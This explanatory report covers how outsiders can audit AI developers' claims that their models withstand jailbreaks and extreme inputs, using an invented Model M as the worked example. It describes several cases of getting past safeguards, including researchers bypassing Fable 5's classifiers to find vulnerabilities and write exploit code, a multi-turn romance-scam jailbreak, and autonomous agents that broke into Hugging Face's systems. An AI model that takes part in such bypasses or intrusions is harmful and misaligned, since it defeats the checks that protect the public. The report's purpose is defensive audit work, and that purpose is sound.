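# Checking developers' claims that frontier AI stays safe under hostile and extreme inputs

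## Safety claims about extreme inputs and who checks them

Developers that release a powerful AI model usually also publish a claim that it is safe to use. Part of that claim concerns extreme inputs, which are far from ordinary use and may be rare or built to make the system fail. Outsiders have trouble checking this part because the developer ran the tests, keeps the results and often shows only a summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. It defines a frontier AI audit as an outside party doing both, with secure access to non-public information.

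Brundage and colleagues use "frontier" for general-purpose models whose capabilities are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so a model can lose the label without anyone changing it. The newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are frontier models. The worked example is Model M, an invented frontier chatbot whose developer, also invented, states that it "remains safe under adversarial and extreme inputs".

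### How a request passes through the safeguards

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop harmful use. Suppose a user asks Model M for help making a pathogen more dangerous. An input classifier, which is a smaller program, first scores the prompt and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. If the prompt gets through, Model M replies. Refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples, is meant to make it decline such requests. An output classifier then scores the reply and can withhold it. Afterwards, monitoring software looks for suspicious patterns across the account's conversations, and staff can ban the user. Developers differ in which of these layers they use and in what order.

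Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, and developers increasingly deploy it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its appeal is that if three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were independent, only one request in a thousand would get past all three. That calculation is doubtful against an attacker, who looks for prompts that every layer misses. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, Help Net Security's article on the International AI Safety Report's findings, describes tests in which layered protections collapsed once attackers wrote prompts to target each filter in sequence.

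### Hostile inputs and rare inputs

Hostile inputs come from an opponent who searches for them by trying a phrasing, reading the reply, changing the phrasing and trying again. Rare inputs, such as a conversation of hundreds of turns, a damaged file or a question that mixes three languages, arrive by chance. The system may still fail on them, even though nobody means harm.

Testers have to measure different things for rare inputs and hostile inputs. For rare inputs, they need to know how often the model fails. If Model M fails in one ordinary conversation in a million and holds two million a day, it fails about twice a day, and a large enough sample of real use would in principle reveal that rate. For hostile inputs, frequency in ordinary use is almost useless as a guide. A string of text that no ordinary user would type has a frequency of about zero until an attacker finds it, but the attacker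 can then use it in every request and post it online for others. Testers therefore need to measure how much skill, time and money, and how many attempts, it takes to find such an input. To do this, they have to search as an attacker would, and if they find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they searched.

Some inputs are both hostile and unusual. The newspaper Business Standard describes an example from a research paper that Anthropic published in November 2026. A user plans a romance scam and presents it, bit by bit, as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, so a test that sends single prompts would pass the model. The failure appears only over the whole conversation. Length alone makes a conversation unusual, and here a hostile user exploits that length. An unusual input can also become a hostile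 one if a user finds a rare failure by accident and tells others, who can then use it as an attack.

### The working vocabulary of a safety test

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A crude example, if it worked, would be to present a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets the model to answer most harmful questions in a field such as biology, with little change from question to question. Each study sets its own cut-off for "most".

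The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but for certain models the expert time needed to find one has risen from minutes to several hours, roughly 40-fold, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). That record would make a claim that nobody can jailbreak Model M implausible from the start, but an auditor could usefully check a claim about how much work a jailbreak takes. Later tests by the research group FAR.AI support this conclusion. In its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which covers weapons-related and cyber misuse, some systems resisted the families of jailbreak that the group tried and others had numerous vulnerabilities. Because FAR.AI used widely accessible jailbreaks, a good score is little evidence that a system would resist an expert with a month to spare.

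A red team is a group of people or programs whose task is to make a system fail. Model M's developer might hire ten specialists for two weeks. The attack success rate is the share of their attempts that a stated scoring rule counts as successful, so if the team makes 400 attempts and six succeed, the rate is 1.5%. This is a rate per attempt. If every attempt had an independent 1.5% chance, a person making ten attempts would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, and a person making fifty would do so more than half the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so assuming independence probably understates how often they succeed. Help Net Security reports a success rate of about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts.

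A judge also has to decide which of the 400 replies count as harmful, six in this case. The judge can be a person or, increasingly, another AI model. Model M's is perhaps a language model with a page of scoring instructions. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warnings that automated judges may favour longer answers or models from their own company, and may pass a harmful reply because it also contains a warning. If Model M's judge missed half of the harmful replies, the true count would be 12 and the true rate 3%. A low rate can also mislead because a model that refuses every question on a subject scores perfectly but is useless to people with good reasons to ask.

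Readers can find the results in two kinds of document. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, reports the model's tests and safeguards; Model M's card gives the 1.5% in a single line. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Model M's safety case would have to connect the 1.5% to the conclusion that the public release gives would-be weapon makers little real help. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI), presents an example of such an argument for misuse safeguards.

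### Why the original analysis is often out of reach

The single line in the system card is based on the developer's original analysis, which comprises its test data, code, transcripts and reasoning. For Model M, this would include the 400 attempts, the replies, the judge's instructions and the memo recording the decision that 1.5% was low enough. Outsiders seldom see any of this. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

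Commercial secrecy accounts for much of the gap. Developers fear that competitors will learn how they build their systems, and the fear has some basis. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even people with ordinary API access have reverse-engineered characteristics of models and extracted training data. But a person with knowledge of past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that what a laboratory counts as crucial intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*).

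Other material is too hazardous to publish. A full set of successful attacks on Model M would show readers how to attack it, and the model's replies might contain dangerous biological information. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how they expect people to misuse models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Governments also withhold details of their own tests. The British trade body techUK (2024) reported that AISI would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish only selected results.

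Even when outsiders analyse an incident, redaction can keep readers from seeing the full analysis. In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, and OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The non-profits told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report.

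Evidence also goes out of date. A developer may retrain a model, move a classifier's threshold or change the surrounding software, and an audit conclusion that was accurate can become misleading "within days or weeks", as Brundage and colleagues put it. The records of Model M's 400 attempts might be perfectly preserved but describe a version that customers can no longer use.

It is also possible that nobody wrote the analysis down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, criticises one policy for promising "advanced security red teaming" without stating what would count as sufficient proof. The review adds that red-teaming gathers evidence more than it proves anything, and that the developer must still explain why its measures are enough. This criticism concerns measures against model theft, so it does not carry over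 directly to jailbreaks, but the same gap could easily occur there. If Model M's developer never decided in advance how many successes out of 400 would be too many, there is no record of that threshold to check.

A reader of the system card sees one percentage and cannot tell whether the transcripts behind it are withheld, out of date or nonexistent.

### Who does the checking

Evaluators classify access by how much of the model they can inspect. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings. Grey-box access falls in between and may include, for instance, the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Access to staff, records and earlier versions of the model is separate from these levels, and it can matter more for checking a claim about past tests.

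Tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a paper on AISI under its former name, argues that only governments can run them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Hersey (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were sharing models with both institutes although no regulation required it. The public sees little of the results. According to techUK, AISI does not intend its tests to label models "safe" or "unsafe". The White House planned to keep even its procedure private, showing its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The administration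 later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR negotiate the terms of their work with each developer. Goyal and colleagues record that, for the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Reuters found that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had flagged gaps in the data.

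Since then, developers have begun to let in embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the aim as giving them the kind of access employees have to systems, staff and documentation, whereas earlier outside evaluations mostly used external interfaces before deployment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

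The assessors' access has limits. A researcher complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal chat. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with employees whom the company has not approved, though OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others. The terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow Apollo to explain in public how redactions affect its conclusions. This right seems valuable because it lets readers judge how much the missing material matters. But the announced work centres on how the models behave during training and internal use. Jailbreaks by members of the public appear to be a side matter at most, so the deepest access now on offer would do little to settle the claim about Model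 M.

Commercial auditors check these claims for a fee. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before, while those it has worked with control their own conclusions and what they publish. An auditor that depends on a developer for access, and perhaps for its next contract, has an obvious reason to soften its criticism.

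Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products. Academics usually work this way. They use Model M as any customer does, with all its safeguards on, and can publish without anyone's permission. But they cannot tell which layer of safeguards stopped an attack or whether the developer changed the system partway through the study, and an account ban may end their work early.

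Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and computing power to try to measure how much deeper access helps. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive, however, for detecting that a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. The study did not test jailbreaks, but the second result is a reason for caution wherever an auditor has only the developer's word that the records are genuine.

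### The steps of an audit

Whoever does the checking, the work follows roughly the same order.

1. Restate the claim so that evidence could prove it wrong, naming the model version, the safeguards, the inputs and the kind of attacker.
2. Read the developer's records, and follow each conclusion back to its criterion, its test, the raw result and the person who decided.
3. Where the original analysis is missing, find out why, and replace as much of it as possible.
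4. Test the system again with hostile and unusual inputs, if possible without warning, as the US Government Accountability Office does in its covert tests of public programmes.
5. Judge what the results prove, both about rare failures that the tests may have missed and about the risk that remains when a bypass takes a given amount of effort.
6. Assess the safety case, looking for specific doubts that would break one of its steps.
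7. Report a conclusion, with the degree of trust in the company that it requires (Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this) and the changes that would end its validity.

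## Restating a safety claim so that it can be checked

No test could contradict the claim "the model is robust to jailbreaks". Suppose a tester gets Model M to explain part of a dangerous procedure and publishes the conversation. The developer can reply that the tester used last month's version, used an interface with fewer filters, or is an expert when the safeguards only have to stop amateurs. It can also reply that the explanation appears in textbooks, or that one success in a thousand attempts is tolerable. Each reply may be fair, but the developer could have stated these conditions before the test. The auditor's first job is to write them into the claim.

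Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every jailbreak reported so far was minor. Both could be right, because the industry had no shared definition of a serious jailbreak.

### Starting from a requirement

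The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers, and the first is to state what the safeguards must achieve. The institute suggests starting from a rule the company already has, such as "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks", and turning it into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so. A successful attack then shows that the safeguards have failed, not just that a user has broken a rule. The institute adds that it is valuable to name the threat actors and any assumptions.

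In the second step, the developer lists its planned safeguards. Some stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep threat actors out, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time. The third step is to gather and document evidence, with outsiders either collecting or assessing it. The fourth is to plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks appear after release. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together are enough to show that the requirement is met, and ideally shares its reasoning with third parties. The institute also offers a template of questions for recording these steps.

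The order protects against a developer that collects its evidence first and then picks a requirement the evidence already meets. But the principles are recommendations, and a developer could satisfy the first one by stating a requirement that is still too loose to test. The auditor then has to supply the requirement's missing parts.

### The system that users meet

A chatbot is a system made up of a model, its classifiers, its settings and the rules for accounts. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A claim that "the model" resists misuse would cover both products but might be true of only one.

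Developers often make the mistake of stating a safety claim about the model alone, when people use a system that may also include classifiers. This can mislead in either direction. Tests of the model without classifiers understate the protection the public has. If the tests are run with every classifier on, they don't show how safe the system is for a business customer whose contract switches some of them off.

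*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI technical report that has not been formally peer reviewed, recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, not once per model. Its other six recommendations cover shared benchmarks, standard reporting of how easily people can bypass safeguards, requirements that tighten as a model becomes more useful for biological harm, reassessment after new findings, trusted access for vetted researchers, and extra oversight where that access relaxes restrictions. The recommendation on configurations seems sound, but it can require a lot of testing, because a developer with three tiers on four platforms may have twelve systems to test. An auditor short of time could start with the weakest configuration that the threat actor can reach, since a sensible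 attacker would choose it.

The claim also needs dates. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and blocked queries fall back to a less capable model. In August 2026 the company retrained the biology classifier to let more harmless questions through, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's own testing. The product kept its name, but a biology test from July was run on a system that no longer exists. A checkable claim therefore names both the model and the version of its safeguards, and expires on a fixed date or when either changes.

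### Inputs and attackers

Model M's original claim covers "adversarial and extreme inputs", which includes everything anyone could send. The auditor has to specify which languages the claim covers, how many turns a conversation can have, whether images and files are included, and whether the model can use tools. Hostile and rare inputs also need separate claims. A claim about rare inputs should give a failure rate, such as fewer than one harmful answer in 100,000 conversations of more than 200 turns, and a claim about hostile inputs should describe the attacker.

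That description covers skill, money and time, and there are at least two kinds of skill. In a July 2026 account of its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic separates expertise in the dangerous subject from expertise in prompting language models. Calling someone a "novice" doesn't specify which kind they lack. A person who knows little biology may be very good at jailbreaks, or may copy one from a forum.

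The attacker specified in the claim also determines who can run the tests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) requires a red team with at least the resources that the developer expects novice attackers to have. If the claim concerns a novice who can spend a month on an attack, an afternoon of red-teaming cannot support it.

### What counts as harmful help

Anthropic's account includes an unusually specific statement of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

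| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (simulated break-ins), finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
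| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, reverse-engineering malware | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |
| Out of scope | Scams without malware, cheating in games | No action by these classifiers, though others may block some requests |

With this list, an auditor can work out which results would count against the classifiers. If Fable 5 writes ransomware, the classifiers have failed. If it scans a public website, they may have worked as intended. If it helps with a romance scam, the result has no bearing on them, even though the scam is harmful. The scope is still imprecise, because "a large fraction" is not a number and whether finding a particular vulnerability counts as high-risk depends on what rival models can do at the time.

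Biology needs its own definitions. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, presents the group's benchmark, which has three graded domains of risk, and recommendations toward a standard definition of "high-risk" biology. The benchmark measures both whether models refuse unsafe requests and whether they permit safe ones.

Another common fault is using a refusal rate alone to measure risk. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's own argument that refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. The rate also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose one version of Model M refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful prompts and answers the other ten with facts from a school textbook. Another version refuses 999 and answers one with the step that a would-be attacker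 was missing. The second version has the better refusal rate but is more dangerous. Fallbacks complicate the count further because a tester must also judge the replacement model's answer.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had only got past the safety margin, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless.

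This conclusion may well be correct, but it is Anthropic's own, and the company explained its categories of minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks in the same announcement where it applied them. Anthropic also reported that government testers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", another phrase that no test could contradict.

The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July is an attempt to settle such arguments in advance. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

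- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. In an audit, this rule prevents a developer from arguing for a lower level after an embarrassing result.

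Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would score as severe, assuming no other tool could have found it then. A jailbreak that did the same today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Measuring against existing tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it also means that a jailbreak's score can fall because other companies' models have become more dangerous. A low score therefore does not prove that the output is harmless.

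In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed a similar scale with four components scored from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale in the meantime. Both scales concern cyberattacks, so an auditor of a biology claim can borrow their structure but has to write new criteria.

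### Setting the threshold

Words such as "universal" need a numerical definition. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A method that works on 70% of them would not count, though it would still be useful to an attacker.

A threshold for the attack success rate has to specify the number of attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the testing company Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is 6.2% for biological misuse of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. A developer that had promised "below 10%" could cite this figure as a pass, even though a user who keeps trying is much more likely to succeed.

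A safety claim needs a threshold as well as any comparison with an earlier model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* observes that laboratories have usually described their safeguards by comparing a model with the version before it. Such a comparison can show that the safeguards improved, but not whether they improved enough.

The developer must also fix the threshold before it sees the results. If Model M's developer learned that six of 400 attacks had succeeded and only then decided that anything under 2% was acceptable, the model could not have failed the test, because the developer could have chosen 3% if eleven attacks had succeeded. The best protection against this is a document that states the threshold and is dated before testing begins.

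### Model M's claim restated

The developer of Model M has since retrained its classifiers and published a new system card. The red team's 1.5% figure no longer appears because it described the old safeguards. The new card claims that a novice cannot get material help with a dangerous biology task. As evidence, it reports 0 harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts and no universal jailbreak in 200 hours of red teaming, but the developer withholds the transcripts.

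| Part of the claim | What the developer states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Model M" | Version number |
| Product tier and safeguard settings | Nothing | Everything |
| Class of inputs | "Test prompts" and red teaming | Languages, files, length of conversation |
| Threat actor and resources | "A novice" | Money, time, accounts, skill at jailbreaking |
| Harmful help | "Material help with a dangerous biology task" | Which task, how much help, and compared with what |
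| Threshold | "Cannot" | Whether one success refutes the claim; the cut-off for "universal" |
| Period covered | Nothing | Start and end dates |

An auditor could fill the gaps like this:

> The claim covers the version of Model M on sale when the system card appeared, used through the public chat application with every safeguard on. It holds for six months or until the developer changes the model or its safeguards, whichever comes first. The threat actor has one ordinary paid account, $500, 40 hours and no biology training beyond school. They may use any jailbreak already published online, and may send text or files in any supported language, in conversations of any length. Fewer than one in 100 such people can get correct guidance on at least half of the task's key steps, beyond what they could find with a search engine or an older model.

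A confidential annex would name the task and its key steps. The numbers are the auditor's proposals, and the auditor should show them to the developer before testing starts, so that the developer can object before it knows which numbers would favor it. If the developer declines to comment, the auditor can test this version of the claim and report that the numbers are the auditor's own.

Evidence could now contradict the claim. Suppose the auditor recruits 20 people who fit the description and gives them a harmless stand-in task of similar difficulty, and two succeed. If the true success rate were one in 100, two or more of the 20 would succeed less than 2% of the time.

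Restating the claim also shows where the developer's evidence falls short of it. The 3,000 prompts may have been single questions from a fixed list, whereas a novice with 40 hours can rephrase and try again. The 200 hours may have been one specialist working for five weeks or 200 volunteers working for an hour each. The red team was looking for a universal jailbreak, but a novice needs only a narrow one that works on a single task. The statement in the system card would still be true if the red team had found several narrow jailbreaks.

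## What the developer's records must show

Model M's developer reports 0 harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts. To check that figure, an auditor has to trace it back to the model's replies, and then forward to the person who approved the release. Records that allow this are traceable, and they form a chain of eight links.

| Link | Record that proves it | What a developer could hide without it |
|---|---|---|
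| Claim | The published wording, with the model version, safeguard settings and date | Tests on a different system from the one on sale |
| Criterion | A dated document giving the threshold, who set it and why | A threshold chosen to fit the result |
| Test design | The prompts and the rule for choosing them, the attack methods, the time and attempts allowed | Easy prompts, or attackers with too little time |
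| Raw result | Every prompt and reply, with timestamps and the model version | Harmful replies that the summary omits |
| Scoring | The judge's version, instructions and measured error rates | Harmful replies that the judge passed |
| Exclusions | A list of every dropped run, with the reason and who dropped it | Failures relabelled as technical errors |
| Conclusion | The calculation that leads from the scored replies to the published figure | Other results that pointed the opposite way |
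| Decision | Minutes naming who approved the release, on what evidence and over what objections | A release that went ahead despite a failed test |

Each run also needs an identifier that appears in the log, the scoring sheet and the list of exclusions, because a full set of transcripts is of little use if nobody can tell which of them the judge scored. The auditor can then trace a sample of runs from the raw log to the published figure to find any that went missing, and trace the figure back to the log to find numbers that no run supports.

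Some links will be missing, and the reason affects how the auditor treats the gap. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes scoring public safety documents so that "not reported" earns little or no credit, while "redacted" can earn partial credit if the developer explains what it withheld and why. The framework also separates the quality of the documentation from confidence in the evidence, because a careful document can rely on tests that no outsider can inspect. It is one person's proposal and covers only public documents, but both distinctions seem just as useful for confidential records.

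### The criterion and the attack

A criteria record should say when the developer fixed the threshold, who fixed it and why they chose that number. If Model M's developer had decided to tolerate two harmful answers in 3,000, the auditor would want to know why it chose two and not 20. Nobody can check a reason like "in line with industry practice". The record should name whoever set the threshold because a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a motive to set a lenient one.

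The record should also give the attack budget (the red team's hours, money, accounts and attempts) and what the team's members knew about the safeguards. For the 200 hours of red teaming on Model M, it should include timesheets showing who worked and for how long, along with the rule for stopping. If the team had a method that worked on half the requests at hour 195 and was still improving it when time ran out, "no universal jailbreak in 200 hours" would be true but misleading about how safe the model is.

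The developer also needs to record why it chose the attacks it used. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds shared AI benchmarks, published *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper criticises existing benchmarks for picking attacks without a principled rationale. As a result, well-known styles of jailbreak dominate the tests, less visible ones are left out, and an outside auditor cannot verify that the selection represents the ways people could attack a model.

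Maple and colleagues propose sorting attacks by how they manipulate the model, not by the harm they aim at, and putting every prompt in exactly one category. Testers sample across the categories and document how they generated each attack, including the settings. They send the plain version of each request first and then the attacked version, so that the effect of the attack is visible. Such a record would make it obvious if Model M's 3,000 prompts were 2,900 plain questions and 100 attacks. The scheme covers only single prompts, so a developer that followed it perfectly could still miss an attack spread over a long conversation.

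### The judge and the dropped runs

For an automated judge, the auditor needs the model's name and version, its full instructions and the cut-off at which it labels a reply harmful. Different instructions can produce a different count from the same 3,000 replies. The auditor also needs to know how often the judge is wrong, and a single accuracy figure can hide serious errors. Suppose the developer checks its judge against human experts on 1,000 replies, of which ten are harmful, and the judge labels all 1,000 safe. Its labels match the experts' 99% of the time, but it has missed every harmful reply. The record should therefore give both the share of harmful replies that the judge passed and the share of harmless replies that it flagged.

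*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), the earlier MLCommons document, presents version 0.5 of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark. It builds on a safety benchmark whose judge is tuned to minimise "false-safe" outcomes, in which the judge passes a reply that breaks the rules. This is sensible for a safety test, though it produces more false alarms. Goel and colleagues want developers to keep the judge's configuration, the evidence of its calibration and any plan for human spot-checks as controlled documents. A judge that does well on ordinary replies may do badly on the unusual ones that attacks produce, such as replies in code or mixed languages, so Maple and colleagues recommend checking its reliability with the attacks in mind.

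Discarding runs can easily remove failures from the results. A run may time out, the software may fail to read a reply, or a tester may leave halfway through. These can be good reasons to discard a result, but the developer should write down the rules for discarding before the test and list every run it discards. It should also keep the replies from those runs and report the result with and without them. If Model M's developer dropped 60 runs as "malformed output" and three of those replies contained dangerous instructions in broken formatting, the published result of zero failures would be wrong.

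Developers also change their methods after seeing results, sometimes for good reason, such as to fix a judge that flags every reply containing the word "virus". The log should give the date of the change, who made it, what that person had already seen, and the result under both the old rule and the new one. Without the old result, an auditor cannot tell whether the developer was fixing a flaw or looking for a better score.

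### Showing that the criterion came first

A developer can show that its criteria document predates the tests by sending the auditor the document's hash beforehand. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it. This is stronger proof than a date typed on the document, which proves very little because anyone can add it later. For example, Model M's developer might send the hash on 4 May and hand over the document after the tests. The auditor then computes the document's hash. If it matches the one sent earlier, the document existed on 4 May and nobody has altered it since.

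The developer reveals nothing hazardous in the meantime, so the method is well suited to biology tests. If the document is short and predictable, an outsider could hash every likely version until one matched, so the developer should add random text to it before hashing.

A dishonest developer could still cheat in at least two ways. It could deposit ten documents in different places, each with a different threshold, and later reveal whichever one the model had passed. Using a single recipient who numbers every deposit prevents this. The developer could also run the tests in April, look at the results, and in May deposit a threshold that it claims to have set before testing. The hash would be genuine, but it would not show that the threshold came before the tests. The auditor therefore needs evidence of when testing began, ideally from a source that the testing team does not control, such as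 a cloud provider's bills or the server's access log.

The run log needs protection as well. If each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, deleting one entry breaks the chain from that point on. A developer could hide the deletion by rebuilding the whole log, but if it had sent the latest hash to an outsider every evening, the rebuilt log wouldn't match those hashes.

Researchers who register their plans in advance face the same problem. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) registered a plan for *Auditing the Audit*, a study of safety benchmarks, on 19 April 2026 and amended it three days later. They give the plan's version-control identifier, which works like a hash, and list seven deviations. For instance, they dropped one of three models and cancelled a check by human annotators. That check would have supported a stronger reading of their main measure, so they renamed the measure and withdrew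 the stronger claims. They also labelled every analysis done after they discovered two software faults as exploratory. An auditor could reasonably ask a developer for a similar list of deviations. The plan's date is weaker evidence than the list, because users of version-control software can set dates on their own computers.

### Templates and minimum sets

A developer can start with the AI Security Institute's template of questions, which the abstract of *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes as "lightweight", to structure its records. The institute accepts evidence including red teaming of safeguards singly or all together, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. It also sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary.

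A completed template gives an auditor a good index to the records. The answers about requirements should lead to the claim and the criterion, and the answers about evidence should lead to the test design and the raw results. None of the institute's five steps is devoted to scoring or exclusions, so the auditor should ask about them separately. Each answer should point to a file, because the answer alone is only the developer's statement.

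The list by Goel and colleagues is closer to an inventory. They designed it for organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and call it a "Minimal Artifact Set" for auditors. It has seven items:

1. a manifest of the benchmark version, with the random seeds, the judge's configuration, the scoring and the grade bands;
2. details of the computer system, down to driver and library versions;
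3. a run log with a registry of hashes, covering prompts, replies, timestamps, model version and attack settings;
4. a report for each type of hazard, with the "Resilience Gap";
5. the updated risk assessment, with an extract from the assessment of the system's impact;
6. an entry in the organisation's list of chosen controls, with the justification;
7. minutes of the management review.

The Resilience Gap is the share of safe replies to plain prompts minus the share of safe replies to the same prompts under attack. If Model M answered safely 98% of the time without attacks and 90% of the time with them, the gap would be eight percentage points.

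The third item contributes most to traceability, and the last two record the decision, which technical teams easily forget to do. The list omits a record of dropped runs. Goel and colleagues also advise setting the maximum acceptable gap before release, which would allow a developer to set it after the test but before the launch. An auditor who uses the list should add that record and the date the developer set the maximum gap.

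### Errors that do not show in the numbers

Complete and honest records can still describe a broken test. Li and colleagues studied this problem in their own software. They were auditing safety benchmarks by editing the questions and watching the scores. A change of layout should leave a score alone, while a change that reverses the point of a question should usually move it. They ran two small open models on five benchmarks, with 200 questions from each, and called each of the ten pairings of model and benchmark a cell. For every cell they computed a ratio:

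> average score change after edits to the meaning ÷ the larger of the average changes after edits to layout and to wording

The ratio's denominator is set to at least 0.01 to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. A ratio well above one means that the score responds more to meaning than to surface details. The work also revealed five kinds of failure that a reader could not have detected from the reported figures.

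- **Edits that never arrived.** The software changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring program built its own prompts and ignored the change. On two benchmarks, 100% of these edits had no effect on the text that the program scored. A check at a different point in the software had put the figure at 0.2% and 1.8%.
- **Unreadable answers.** A text-matching rule could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's replies on a test of truthfulness. The software counted the other 56% as wrong.
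- **Scoring against the benchmark's own rules.** One model scored 99% on a test of stereotyping, which looks like excellent fairness. The software had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer.
- **Unreliable error margins.** The software drew its samples of original and edited questions separately, although each edited question belongs with its original. The resulting margins were unreliable.
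- **A measure that did not suit the benchmark.** In one test of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the question swaps one group of people for another. The ratio treats that steadiness as a defect.

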